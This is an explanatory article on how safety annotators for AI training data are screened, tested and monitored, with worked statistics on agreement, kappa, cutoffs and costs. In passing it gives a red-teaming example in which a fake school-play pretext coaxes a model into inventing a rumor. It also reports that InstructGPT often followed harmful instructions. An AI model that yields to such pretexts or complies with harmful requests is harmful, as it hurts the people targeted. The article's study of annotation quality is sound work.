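# Screening, qualification tests and ongoing quality control for safety annotators

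## What do safety annotators do, and how do their labels go wrong?

Safety annotators are paid workers who label, rank or write text that developers use to train an AI model to behave safely, or to test whether it does. They judge which of two chatbot answers is better, mark prompts and answers as harmful or harmless, and write examples of how a model should reply to a sensitive request. Some papers call them labelers. Because models learn from these judgments, a careless or mistaken judgment can affect how the finished model behaves.

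Some annotators are employees of large technology companies, while others pick up single tasks on crowdwork platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, with minimal context and little or no training, according to *Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI used a screening test to select about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, its 2022 language model trained on human feedback. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a data company's core group of 20 to 30 long-term annotators for a more recent safety dataset.

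### Three kinds of work

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) sorts annotation tasks into evaluation, labeling and production. In safety work, evaluation means comparing answers, labeling means marking harmful content, and production means writing text.

Suppose a user asks whether rice left out overnight is safe to eat. Answer A says to throw it away. Answer B says, in a much friendlier tone, that thorough reheating will fix it. A is better, because reheating does not destroy the toxin that bacteria can leave in cooked rice. The annotator records which answer they judge better, and this is called a preference label. Annotators often rank more than two answers at once. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had annotators rank between four and nine answers to a prompt, which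 gives between six and 36 pairs.

An annotator marking harm has to say whether the model's answer is harmful. Suppose a user calls a coworker a lazy pig and asks for a limerick about him, and the model declines and offers to write a neutral farewell card instead. The correct label is "harmless". The wording of the question matters. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because annotators had to guess too much about how people would use the text. They instead asked narrower yes-or-no questions, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected class.

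In the third kind of work, annotators write new text. Some write demonstrations, which are the replies that the model should have given. If a teenager asks the model how to lock his sister out of her phone as a prank, the annotator writes a friendly refusal that suggests a harmless prank instead. Annotators also write hostile test prompts, a practice known as red teaming. For example, an annotator might claim to be writing a school play to get the model to invent a nasty rumor about a classmate.

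### How labels enter a model

Preference labels usually go into a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. In the standard formula, the gap between two scores gives the probability that an annotator would prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The main model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and further training pushes the main model toward higher-scoring answers, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use demonstrations more directly, by training the model to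 imitate them. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) notes that human feedback covers only a small fraction of possible text, so a reward model can give wrong scores to answers unlike any in its training data. A consistent mistake in the labels can therefore affect answers that no annotator read.

The damage from bad labels is also hard to detect afterwards, because a reward model's accuracy may barely fall. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped a growing share of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public set of preference labels from the AI company Anthropic, and trained reward models on the result. With 10% of the labels swapped, accuracy on pairs of answers fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap between the better and the worse answer shrank much faster, halving at about 16% swapped labels in the smaller of two reward models and at about 33% in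 the larger. Swapping the close calls did far more harm than swapping the easy pairs. Both reward models were tiny by current standards (the larger had 2 billion parameters), so the exact percentages may not carry over to big systems.

Harmlessness labels can instead train a safety classifier, a separate model that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes one such classifier, trained on a dataset called WildGuardTrain. The dataset has labels, credited to human annotators, for whether the prompt is safe, whether the response is safe, and whether the model refused. For each prompt labeled "unsafe", an AI model then named the trick used to get around a model's safeguards. Prompts labeled "safe" were automatically marked "benign", so a wrong "safe" label could produce a second wrong label.

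*Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that when people relabeled prompts from WildGuardMix, the collection that includes WildGuardTrain, the new label contradicted the old one on 27.5% of the prompts. Training on the new labels raised the classifier's F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, from 0.800 to 0.811. That gain, small for so many changed labels, suggests that the new labels were somewhat better, but it does not show that a quarter of the old ones were wrong.

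### Five causes of a bad label

Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications, interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects, and concluded that the right fix depends on the cause of the problem. For example, the fix is a break if the annotator is tired and a clearer guideline if they are confused. For safety work, it helps to distinguish between inattention, misreading of the guideline, missing knowledge, deliberate cheating, and honest disagreement, which is not an error.

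Inattention is the most obvious of these. The work is repetitive and often unpleasant, and Qian and colleagues list burnout and secondary trauma among its documented effects on workers. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports signs of fading attention in a project that labelled the sentiment of political text in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Annotators mixed up "negative" and "neutral" from the first batch to the last, probably because the texts were ambiguous. In the late batches, though, confusion rose across all pairs of labels, and one annotator's runs of identical answers grew longer. The same pattern should appear in safety labels.

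Written justifications are limited evidence that annotators paid attention. Wu asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and then explain the choice. On four trials per person, the explanation page showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants didn't object in 91% of these 200 trials, and their explanations were no shorter or quicker to write than explanations of their real choices. The original choices may still have been careful, since participants could no longer see the two answers side by side. But the result shows that people can write a fluent reason for a label they would not endorse.

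Annotators can also misread the instructions, even when they are working hard. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied a dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations. Their task was to judge the model's response. The researchers fitted a small set of readable rules to each person's labels and compared them with rules fitted to safety experts' labels. Some annotators systematically marked a conversation unsafe when the user had written something harmful, even if the model had replied safely. In the limerick example, such a person would mark the polite refusal as harmful because the request was nasty. Paying closer attention would not fix this error, and a second annotator who misread the instruction the same way would not catch it.

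Labels also go wrong when annotators lack knowledge. An annotator who has never heard of the toxin in old rice may well choose answer B, which is kinder and sounds sensible. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) looked at how different errors affect the overall scores that people give to AI answers. Refusals had the largest effect, and factual errors had a much smaller one. Some of those annotators may have noticed the errors and not minded. But an annotator who can't spot a false statement can't mark it down, and the reward model then learns from a preference for confident prose.

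Some annotators cheat to get paid without doing the work. They click at random, always give the most common answer, or hand the task to a chatbot. Harvey and colleagues cite a large literature on workers who game annotation tasks, and two of their ten interviewees raised unwanted chatbot use as a problem. When the interviewees talked about errors in general, though, they tended to think of honest mistakes, such as those from fatigue. A chatbot's preference label is bad even when it looks reasonable, because the developer paid to find out what people prefer.

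Careful annotators can also disagree. One may prefer a brief refusal while another wants the reasons explained, and *Diverging Preferences* (2024) lists refusals among the frequent subjects of such disagreements. Experts disagree too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) found that three psychiatrists using the same rubric agreed poorly, and least on suicide and self-harm.

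Researchers can also cause labeling errors when their guidelines leave a case open or an item gives too little information to decide. Oesterling and colleagues found that some annotators marked a response unsafe because the model had changed the subject instead of refusing, and the safety policy did not make clear whether changing the subject was acceptable. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who treated low agreement as annotator error and refused to pay large numbers of people, although low agreement among so many annotators is more likely due to unclear instructions or unanswerable items.

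A test before hiring is best at finding gaps in knowledge, which change little between the test and the job. It can also find misreading if it uses the project's own guideline, but *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) notes that annotators' understanding of a guideline shifts as they work, so someone who passes may misread it later. Inattention mostly appears during the work, since most people can concentrate for an hour with a job at stake. Cheating may also start only after hiring, because a dishonest applicant can take the test honestly. A test with a single answer key will count honest disagreement as a lack of skill.

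### Agreement rate and kappa

The usual measure of label quality is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two people give the same label or an annotator's label matches an answer key. It is simple to compute but easy to misread, especially when one label is much more common than the other.

Suppose that, according to the key, 90 of 100 answers are harmless and 10 are harmful. Annotator 1 labels them all harmless without reading them. Annotator 2 reads them all, catches seven of the ten harmful answers, and wrongly flags seven harmless ones.

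| | Annotator 1 (always "harmless") | Annotator 2 (reads the answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers, marked harmless | 90 | 83 |
| Harmless answers, marked harmful | 0 | 7 |
| Harmful answers, marked harmful | 0 | 7 |
| Harmful answers, marked harmless | 10 | 3 |
| Agreement rate with the key | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 90% | 78.8% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.53 |

Kappa corrects for chance:

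kappa = (agreement rate − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two sources would be expected to agree if each kept its own mix of labels but assigned them at random. Annotator 1 labels every answer "harmless" and 90% are harmless in the key, so chance agreement is 1.00 × 0.90 = 0.90. That equals Annotator 1's actual agreement with the key, so kappa is 0. For Annotator 2, who labels 86% of answers "harmless", chance agreement is 0.86 × 0.90 + 0.14 × 0.10 = 0.788, and kappa is 0.53. The two annotators have the same agreement rate, although Annotator 1 missed every harmful answer.

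The same correction gives a lower agreement figure for preference labels. Ouyang and colleagues report that the annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed 72.6% of the time. If ties never occur and each side wins half the comparisons, annotators would agree 50% of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.45.

When one label dominates, a few mistakes can lower kappa sharply. Suppose two answers in 100 are harmful, and an annotator catches one, misses the other and wrongly flags two more. Agreement is 97%, but kappa is only 0.39. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that this effect becomes visible once one category makes up more than 60% of the items, and harmless items may well exceed that share in safety data. A team does better to check raw agreement, kappa and the number of harmful items missed. As Harvey and colleagues stress, high agreement or a high kappa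 doesn't prove that the labels are right, because annotators who share a misreading will agree with one another.

### Three researchers and 200 workers

Eight of the ten people in those interviews checked quality partly by reading a subset of the labels themselves. This works well on a small project, but on a large one researchers can read only a small fraction of the labels. Suppose 200 workers each produce 300 labels a week, for a total of 60,000. Three researchers who each check 200 labels a week would read 600 of them, or 1%. Reading them all at that pace would take 300 researchers.

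If 600 weekly checks are spread evenly across the 200 workers, each worker gets three. If Annotator 1 from the table is one of them, the chance that all three checked items are harmless, and that the labels look perfect, is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, because one item in ten is harmful. After four weeks and twelve checks, the chance is still about 28%, and this worker has delivered 1,200 labels.

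Teams therefore spread the checking over several stages, roughly in this order:

1. A screening test decides who joins the annotator pool.
2. A qualification task, which is a graded sample of the real work, admits an annotator to one particular project.
3. Gold questions, items with known answers among the ordinary ones, measure accuracy while the work goes on.
4. Attention checks tell the annotator which option to pick, and so show whether anyone is reading.
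5. Self-consistency checks give an annotator the same item twice and compare the answers.
6. In tiered review, more trusted workers check the labels of others before researchers see them.
7. In a spot audit, researchers read a sample of the finished labels themselves.
8. Removal takes an annotator who keeps failing off the project, and leaves the researchers to decide whether that person's earlier labels can stay.

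## How did OpenAI screen the labelers for InstructGPT, and did the screening matter?

OpenAI screened applicants for the InstructGPT project with a test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked model answers, wrote their own answers, and said which kinds of sensitive speech they could recognize. It is unclear whether the test improved the labels. OpenAI also hired some annotators without it, and they did no worse on the measures the company published, but those measures are weak evidence of skill at spotting harm.

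The approach grew out of an earlier OpenAI project on summarizing Reddit posts, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). In previous work, annotators had liked summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. To avoid this, the researchers gave annotators detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room, sent regular feedback, and kept measuring how often annotators agreed with them. On a subset of the comparisons, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

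For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues kept the chat room and the detailed instructions. They added the screening test because the new prompts covered far more than summaries and sometimes touched on sensitive topics.

### The four criteria

The team found its 40 or so contractors through the freelancing platform Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI, and judged candidates on four criteria:

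| Criterion | What the candidate did | What researchers looked at | Soft cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging sensitive text | Marked which prompts and answers were sensitive | Agreement with their own labels | 75% |
| Ranking | Ordered several model answers by overall quality | Agreement with their own rankings | 75% |
| Writing demonstrations | Answered a small set of sensitive prompts that called for nuance | Their own ratings of each answer from 1 to 7, averaged | 6 |
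| Knowledge of different groups | Named the topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge | The candidate's own report | None |

The last criterion was a substitute for choosing contractors by demographic group, which the researchers could not legally do. They wanted a team that could collectively recognize sensitive speech about many kinds of people, so they asked candidates, "For what topics or cultural groups are you comfortable identifying sensitive speech?" This measures confidence more than knowledge. Someone who wrongly believes they know every insult used against a religious minority looks better on this question than a cautious person who knows most of them. The right candidate also depends on who else is on the team, since a tenth person who is comfortable judging American politics adds less than the first.

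The researchers used anonymized results to look for people who did well on all four criteria. Because the fourth was subjective, they made the final choice by judgment and treated the cutoffs as soft. In principle, they could accept a candidate who scored 73% on flagging and reject one who scored 80%.

Nineteen contractors, about half the team, answered a voluntary, anonymous survey that gives a rough idea of who passed the screening. Of those 19, about half described themselves as Southeast Asian and about three-quarters were under 35. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. Nobody identified as Middle Eastern or Indigenous, and nobody was 65 or older, though the contractors who didn't reply may have included such people. The survey gives little evidence that asking candidates what they felt comfortable with produced the broad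 coverage the researchers wanted.

### What the test measured

Ouyang and colleagues defined "sensitive" text as anything that could stir up strong negative feelings, including toxic, sexual, violent, judgmental and political text. This covers plenty of harmless material, such as a fair summary of an election debate. It would not cover the friendly but false advice about reheating old rice, which would upset nobody but could make someone ill. A candidate could therefore get a perfect score on flagging sensitive text and still miss that kind of harm.

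A high score means that the candidate and the researchers roughly agree on what counts as "sensitive". That is useful to a company that needs people to apply its policy, even if agreement with researchers isn't always the right target.

The 75% cutoff could be strict or very lenient, depending on how many test items were sensitive. The researchers don't report that number. Here is what the cutoff would allow on a test of 100 items with three different mixes:

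| Sensitive items, by the researchers' labels | Score of a candidate who never flags anything | Sensitive items a candidate could miss and still score 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | all 10 |
| 30 | 70% | 25 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |

If only ten items were sensitive, a candidate could pass without flagging anything. Even if half the items were sensitive, a candidate could miss half of those and still pass, as long as they made no other mistakes. A separate minimum for the share of sensitive items caught would fix this.

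The same 75% cutoff is much more demanding for rankings. If a candidate ranks four answers, there are six pairs to compare with the researchers' ranking. Swapping two neighboring answers reverses one pair, for an agreement rate of 83%. Reversing two pairs lowers it to 67%. If the researchers scored rankings this way, a candidate could reverse an average of only one and a half pairs out of six and still pass. Researchers in the summarization project, which involved a different task, agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so some of them might have failed a similar test.

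The writing test was closest to the job, because researchers could read the kind of answer the candidate would later produce. But because the ratings were averaged, a candidate could meet the cutoff despite one terrible answer: five answers rated 7 and one rated 1 average exactly 6. For safety work, it would make sense to look at the lowest rating too.

Sensitive prompts were also a small part of the work that followed. Annotators marked 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts and 0.9% of the demonstration prompts as containing sensitive content. If those shares held throughout, about 2,300 of the 33,000 reward-model prompts and 115 of the 12,700 demonstration prompts were sensitive. Most of the annotators' work was ordinary, such as judging stories and lists of ideas, and the ranking test was more relevant to that work than the flagging test. A rare sensitive prompt can still matter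 a lot, since a bad demonstration teaches the model a bad reply.

### What the screening cost

The researchers had to label the sensitive items, rank the answers, and read every demonstration that candidates wrote. Once the researchers have made an answer key, software can score the flagging and ranking tests, so extra candidates add little work to those tests. Each extra candidate does add more demonstrations to grade, which takes more time.

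Ouyang and colleagues do not report how many people applied or how long the grading took. If a company needed 200 annotators and one applicant in five passed, it would have to screen 1,000 people. If each applicant wrote ten answers and each answer took two minutes to grade, the grading would take about 333 hours, or nearly three full weeks for each of three researchers. Giving the automatically scored tests first would halve that time if they removed half the applicants.

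The expense of screening was easier to justify for InstructGPT because most comparisons went to only one annotator, to save money. There was usually no second label to check for mistakes, so the quality of the data depended heavily on who was hired. The researchers also kept the team small so that they could communicate closely with people who did the task full-time. It is therefore hard to say how well the same screening would work for a team of hundreds, where annotators would get much less help after they were hired.

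### Annotators who did not take the test

Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group of annotators from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. These "held-out labelers" produced no training data. The researchers wanted to know whether people who hadn't trained InstructGPT would also like its answers. They didn't set out to measure the value of screening, but their study allows a rough comparison of screened and unscreened labelers.

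Unscreened labelers agreed with each other 77.3% of the time (±1.3 percentage points), compared with 72.6% (±1.5) for screened labelers, so the gap is probably too large to be chance. If the screening was meant to build a team whose members gave the same labels, this result is evidence that it didn't work.

But annotators can also agree because they share a mistake. If nobody in a group knows about the toxin in old rice, everyone might choose the dangerous answer, and they would agree 100% of the time. If 70% of a better-informed group chose the safe answer and 30% chose the dangerous one, two people picked at random would agree only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), even though most of the group was right. Screened annotators may have disagreed more because some of them noticed problems that others missed. The published figures can't confirm this, because they don't show how often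 either group agreed with researchers about harm.

The groups may also have judged different material. The unscreened group worked only on evaluations, while the screened group also labeled training data, under instructions that changed during the project. Some comparisons are much harder than others, and in the summarization project, agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the weakest annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the strongest on the easiest. A difference in difficulty could easily explain a gap of under five points.

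Both groups preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it was built on, at about the same rate. This is good evidence that InstructGPT's advantage didn't depend on the tastes of the people who trained it, but weak evidence about whether screening mattered, because the choice was often easy. In a direct comparison of the largest models, annotators preferred InstructGPT's answer 85% of the time. GPT-3 was more likely to ignore the instruction altogether, which an annotator can notice without much skill.

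Harmful answers would have been a better test of the two groups of annotators. But most of the problems covered by the yes-or-no questions about harm were so rare in answers to customers' prompts that the researchers couldn't find significant differences even between models. The data could therefore hardly show whether one group was better than the other at catching harm.

The researchers also split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on the preferences of four groups, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time, so the labels mostly reflected preferences that the annotators shared. The experiment doesn't show what screening added, because all the annotators who supplied the training data had been screened.

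None of this evidence comes from a controlled trial, since nobody randomly assigned applicants to be screened or not. Any filtering by Upwork and Scale AI had also already affected both groups, so the unscreened annotators may have been much better than people recruited from an open crowdwork site. A controlled trial would give all applicants the test, hire some at random regardless of score, and have everyone label the same items under the same instructions. The items would need to include enough known harmful answers to show who catches them. If test scores predicted performance, the test would be worth giving.

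In the summarization project, researchers tried leaving out labels from annotators who agreed with them less often, but this didn't improve the reward model. These annotators had already passed a paid training stage, so the result doesn't show that a company can hire anyone. Removing people also leaves less training data, which may have canceled out any benefit. The result still suggests that, once a team has removed the worst candidates, being pickier about agreement may not help much. I would be more cautious about applying this to safety labels, where one annotator could consistently miss a whole type of harm.

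### Helpfulness came first in training

Screening can't make up for instructions that give annotators the wrong priorities. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling training data. For the final evaluations, they told annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what the researchers really cared about.

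Suppose the teenager from the earlier example asks how to lock his sister out of her phone. One answer gives steps that work, and the other suggests a harmless prank. A careful annotator would rank the working steps first under the training instructions, but would probably choose the prank under the evaluation instructions. Someone with a perfect score on the flagging test would therefore recognize the request as a problem and still produce a training label that favors the harmful answer.

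The researchers made this choice because teaching a model when to refuse meant making difficult design decisions, which they left to later work. Different applications carry different risks, and a model trained to refuse might also turn down innocent requests. But they say perhaps the models' greatest limitation is that, in most cases, they follow the user's instructions even if that could lead to harm. When the prompt called for maximum bias, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

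The researchers also told annotators to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and they suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. Better screening would not have prevented the hedging, and might have made it worse by selecting people who followed the instruction more faithfully.

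All 19 annotators who answered a satisfaction survey agreed that it was clear what they were supposed to do, 11 of them strongly. Yet the screened annotators disagreed with each other on more than a quarter of comparisons. People can find instructions clear and still apply them differently, so a team needs to compare their labels as well as ask whether they understand the task.

### What developers have disclosed since 2022

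OpenAI has published no comparable account of how it chose annotators for later models, according to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025). The paper surveys public documents on six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, and covers how each company hired, selected and prepared its annotators. Most of the useful detail comes from papers published in 2022 and 2023.

Anthropic described a lighter selection process in 2022, but in later documents it mainly says that outside platforms hire and manage the workers. Meta described entry tests for Llama 2 in 2023 and gave no similar details for Llama 3 or Llama 4. Google said that for Gemini it considered diversity in some data projects and followed good practice on working conditions, but it did not explain how it screened or trained annotators. Chalkidis found nothing on the subject for Google's Gemma models or Alibaba's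 Qwen models.

Commercial secrecy may explain this silence, but Chalkidis puts more weight on other explanations: companies now write more about reasoning and new capabilities, they may have changed little in how they collect human feedback, and they increasingly use feedback from AI models. Chalkidis also criticizes the silence for hiding the people who do the work, since journalists have reported large-scale outsourcing that the companies' documents do not acknowledge.

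A company may screen annotators carefully without publishing anything about it, and a survey of public documents can't rule this out. The newest models Chalkidis covers are GPT-5 and Claude 4, both from 2025, so the survey doesn't show whether developers have disclosed more with later models.

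## How is a qualification test built, and what does a pass prove?

To build a qualification test, researchers choose items from the real task, agree on the answers, and admit candidates who match enough of them. If the test is long enough, a pass is good evidence that someone understood the instructions and could apply them that day. It is poor evidence of how carefully they will work three weeks later, or how they will judge a kind of harm the test didn't cover.

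Meta's tests for Llama 2, its 2023 family of language models, are among the most thorough that any developer has described. There were four:

| Test | What candidates did | What they needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, in about 50 minutes | 90% on the first part, then an average of 4 on the other two |
| 2 | 42 questions on sensitive topics and ranking answers, including two written answers | Agreement with Meta's criteria on 80% of answers, and 4 out of 5 for the writing |
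| 3 | 31 questions on grading and ranking answers | Agreement with Meta's team on more than 26 |
| 4 | Answers to at least six of 18 prompts | An average above 4 |

Candidates who scored below 90% on the first part of the first test went no further, so nobody had to grade their writing. The fourth test was closest to the job of writing demonstrations, but it let candidates choose their prompts, so someone who writes badly about suicide could skip any prompt that mentioned it.

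### Choosing the items

*Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023) describes how its researchers chose the items for a test of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. A model wrote two answers to each of 200 prompts from Reddit and Stack Exchange. Four researchers each judged every pair, recording which answer they preferred or that neither was significantly better. They kept ten items on which all four had picked the same answer and the choice took careful reading. At two minutes each, the 800 judgments would take about 27 hours of researcher time.

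The question about leftover rice would be a good test item because the wrong answer is friendly and sounds sensible. Anyone could get an item right at a glance if one of its two answers were random words, so that would be a bad item.

Using four researchers makes chance agreement less likely. Two people choosing at random between two answers agree half the time, while four all agree only one time in eight. If the four researchers chose at random on all 200 pairs, they would still all agree on about 25. Asking each researcher for a reason would help filter out these pairs.

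Using only items with unanimous answers also makes the test more clear-cut than the job. Researchers in OpenAI's summarization project often disagreed with each other, so a test of unanimous items would leave out much of that project's work. Excluding disputed items is fair to candidates, who shouldn't fail for taking one side of a real dispute, but their scores will overstate how often they agree with researchers on ordinary items.

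Crowd workers can supply the answer key instead. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 15 workers labeled 19 quotes from one collection of texts, and the researchers chose four test questions on which 13 or 14 of the 15 had agreed. This saves the researchers time, but it can make a common misreading the official answer. If most workers mark a polite refusal as harmful because the request was nasty, a candidate who reads the guideline correctly will lose a point.

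The answer key should also be balanced, so that nobody can pass by always choosing the same option. *SessionIntentBench* (2025), a test of how well AI models understand online shoppers, excluded workers during screening for overwhelmingly favoring one option. One had chosen option B in 5,540 of 7,644 answers.

Qualification items should stay out of the main dataset too, or annotators may recognize them later. *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, drew its qualification items from a separate pool for this reason.

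### Setting the cutoff

A candidate's score depends partly on luck, and luck matters more on a short test. If a candidate has the same chance p of getting each item right, and the items are independent, the chance of passing a test with n items and a cutoff of c is:

P(pass) = the sum, for every k from c to n, of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k items the candidate gets right. On a ten-item test with a cutoff of 8, a weak candidate who is right 70% of the time has a 23.3% chance of getting exactly eight answers correct, a 12.1% chance of nine, and a 2.8% chance of ten. These add up to a 38% chance of passing.

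The next table compares this candidate with a strong one, who is right 90% of the time. The last column applies if half the applicants are weak and half are strong.

| Test | Weak candidate passes | Strong candidate passes | Weak share of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 items, at least 8 right | 38% | 93% | 29% |
| 10 items, at least 9 right | 15% | 74% | 17% |
| 10 items, all right | 2.8% | 35% | 7% |
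| 31 items, at least 27 right | 2.4% | 81% | 3% |

Requiring a perfect score on the short test keeps weak candidates out, but nearly two-thirds of strong candidates also fail. The longer test keeps out about as many weak candidates and fails far fewer strong ones. It has the same length and cutoff as Meta's third test, but Meta's questions included grades and rankings, so these percentages are only a rough guide to how that test performed.

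Suppose a company needs 200 annotators, each item takes two minutes, and candidates earn $15 an hour. The two tests then compare as follows:

| | 10 items, cutoff 8 | 31 items, cutoff 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates needed | 305 | 482 |
| Paid hours | 102 | 498 |
| Cost | about $1,500 | about $7,500 |
| Strong candidates rejected | 11 | 47 |
| Weak annotators hired | 58 | 6 |

The longer test costs about $6,000 more and keeps out 52 weak annotators. If each annotator produces 300 labels a week, replacing those 52 with strong annotators prevents about 3,100 wrong labels a week. The extra cost is less than $2 per wrong label prevented in the first week alone, which seems well worth it for a project that lasts months but may not be for a small study that needs a few hundred labels in total.

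The value of a pass also depends on who applies. If 90% of applicants are weak, 79% of those who pass the ten-item test are weak, compared with 21% of those who pass the longer one. A test that works well on contractors from a good agency could therefore work badly on an open crowdwork site.

Several published cutoffs are stricter than they look. *Trust or Escalate* (2024), which compares AI judges with human ones, used a ten-item test and admitted people who scored "more than 80%". Read literally, this requires at least nine correct answers, which gives a weak candidate a 15% chance of passing, compared with 38% if eight were enough. Twenty-one annotators passed.

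*Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* required a score above 85% and gave half a point for answering "neither", so candidates needed at least nine points out of ten. They could pass with one wrong answer or two answers of "neither".

Long tests can support higher cutoffs. *Towards Fine-Grained Information* (2023), a paper on translation errors, required candidates to label 100 examples with at least 95% accuracy. A candidate who is right 90% of the time would have only about a 6% chance of passing, while one who is right 98% of the time would almost always pass.

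A long test can still be too strict. *RiskCueBench* (2026), a benchmark about early signs of danger in videos, tested workers on 50 videos and required more than 98% agreement with experts on the categories. If each video had one category label, a single mistake meant failure, and a person with 98% accuracy would pass only 36% of the time. The project ended up with seven annotators. That cutoff would probably be impractical for a company that needs hundreds.

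Giving several tests in a row also screens out good candidates. If a strong candidate has an 80% chance of passing each of four tests, and the results are independent, the chance of passing all four is 41%.

### Feedback, second attempts and leaked answers

A second attempt can let many good candidates pass after failing by bad luck, but retakes are much safer when the test is long. With two tries at the 31-item test, using new questions each time, strong candidates pass 96% of the time and weak ones only 4.7%. On the ten-item test with a cutoff of 8, a second try raises the weak candidate's chance of passing from 38% to 62%.

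Feedback between attempts can help people who misread the guideline but may do well once someone explains the mistake. *NormBank* (2023), a collection of social norms, gave workers a practice round if they got at least five test questions right on the first try. The researchers then wrote 75 to 200 words of personal feedback on each practice submission. At six minutes per review, feedback on three submissions from each of 200 workers would take 60 hours.

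Researchers sometimes train their own colleagues in a similar way. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, a review of how research papers report human evaluations, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained three contributors to extract the details from each paper. Each contributor labeled ten papers, discussed the disagreements with a lead researcher, and then labeled five more. The training took three weeks, and the contributors reached 73% agreement. It would be hard to give 200 people this much attention.

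Feedback does make it easier for answers to leak, because a candidate who learns all the right answers can share them with the next applicant. If a weak candidate knows three of the ten answers in advance, they need only five of the other seven to reach the cutoff of 8, and their chance of passing rises from 38% to 65%.

It is safer to explain mistakes on practice items and keep the graded items secret. Researchers can also give each candidate a random selection from a larger bank of questions. If many candidates used to fail an item and suddenly almost none do, the item has probably leaked, and researchers should replace it. Each replacement needs the same careful labeling as the original, so researchers should set aside time for this from the start.

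Trying out the test before using it to hire anyone is also worthwhile. The *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) describes a test for people who label emotions in recorded speech. In the first pilot, 40% of candidates passed. The researchers then chose recordings with stronger emotions to make the test easier, but the pass rate fell to 23.5%. In a later version, 55.9% passed, with slightly better agreement between annotators and slightly lower accuracy at recognizing the emotions. The researchers concluded that stricter tests could improve the data slightly, but that an overly complex test shrinks the pool of annotators without much benefit.

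### How many people pass

Pass rates vary between tests. *EgoNormia* (2025), a benchmark of how well AI models understand social norms in everyday physical situations, paid 350 candidates $1 each to take its screening test, and 33% passed, at a cost of about $3 per qualified annotator before platform fees. The test checked whether people followed instructions, knew the terminology, and could both identify and write appropriate actions for a scene. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) gave 787 candidates 20 samples that experts had already rated, and 167 (21%) passed.

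Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, used a two-stage test to find Mechanical Turk workers who could judge summaries. All 200 candidates already had an approval rate of at least 99% and more than 1,000 approved tasks. In the first stage, candidates read definitions and examples and explained the instructions in their own words. They then answered six yes-or-no questions about each of three summaries, such as whether everything in the summary appeared in the original article. The last summary included an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers.

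Candidates could make at most one mistake in the 18 judgments. Eight made none and 18 made one, so 26 moved on to the second stage, which consisted of rating 40 summaries in ten batches and took about an hour. Seven never started and another seven stopped partway, leaving 12, or 6% of the original 200. The second stage mostly measured whether candidates would finish a long and rather dull task, which is useful to know about a future annotator.

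| Test | Candidates | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* | 1,000 | 29 | 3% |
| Zhang and colleagues, both stages | 200 | 12 | 6% |
| *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* | 787 | 167 | 21% |
| *EgoNormia* | 350 | about 116 | 33% |
| *SafeTutors*, crowd workers | 33 | 24 | 73% |

The tests with the highest and lowest pass rates both had ten items, so the number of questions is a poor guide to how many people will pass. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* used deliberately tricky comparisons, and its researchers also read candidates' written reasons and removed people whose reasons made no sense. This extra step was worthwhile because, if all 1,000 applicants had chosen between the two answers at random, about 11 would still have scored at least nine out of ten.

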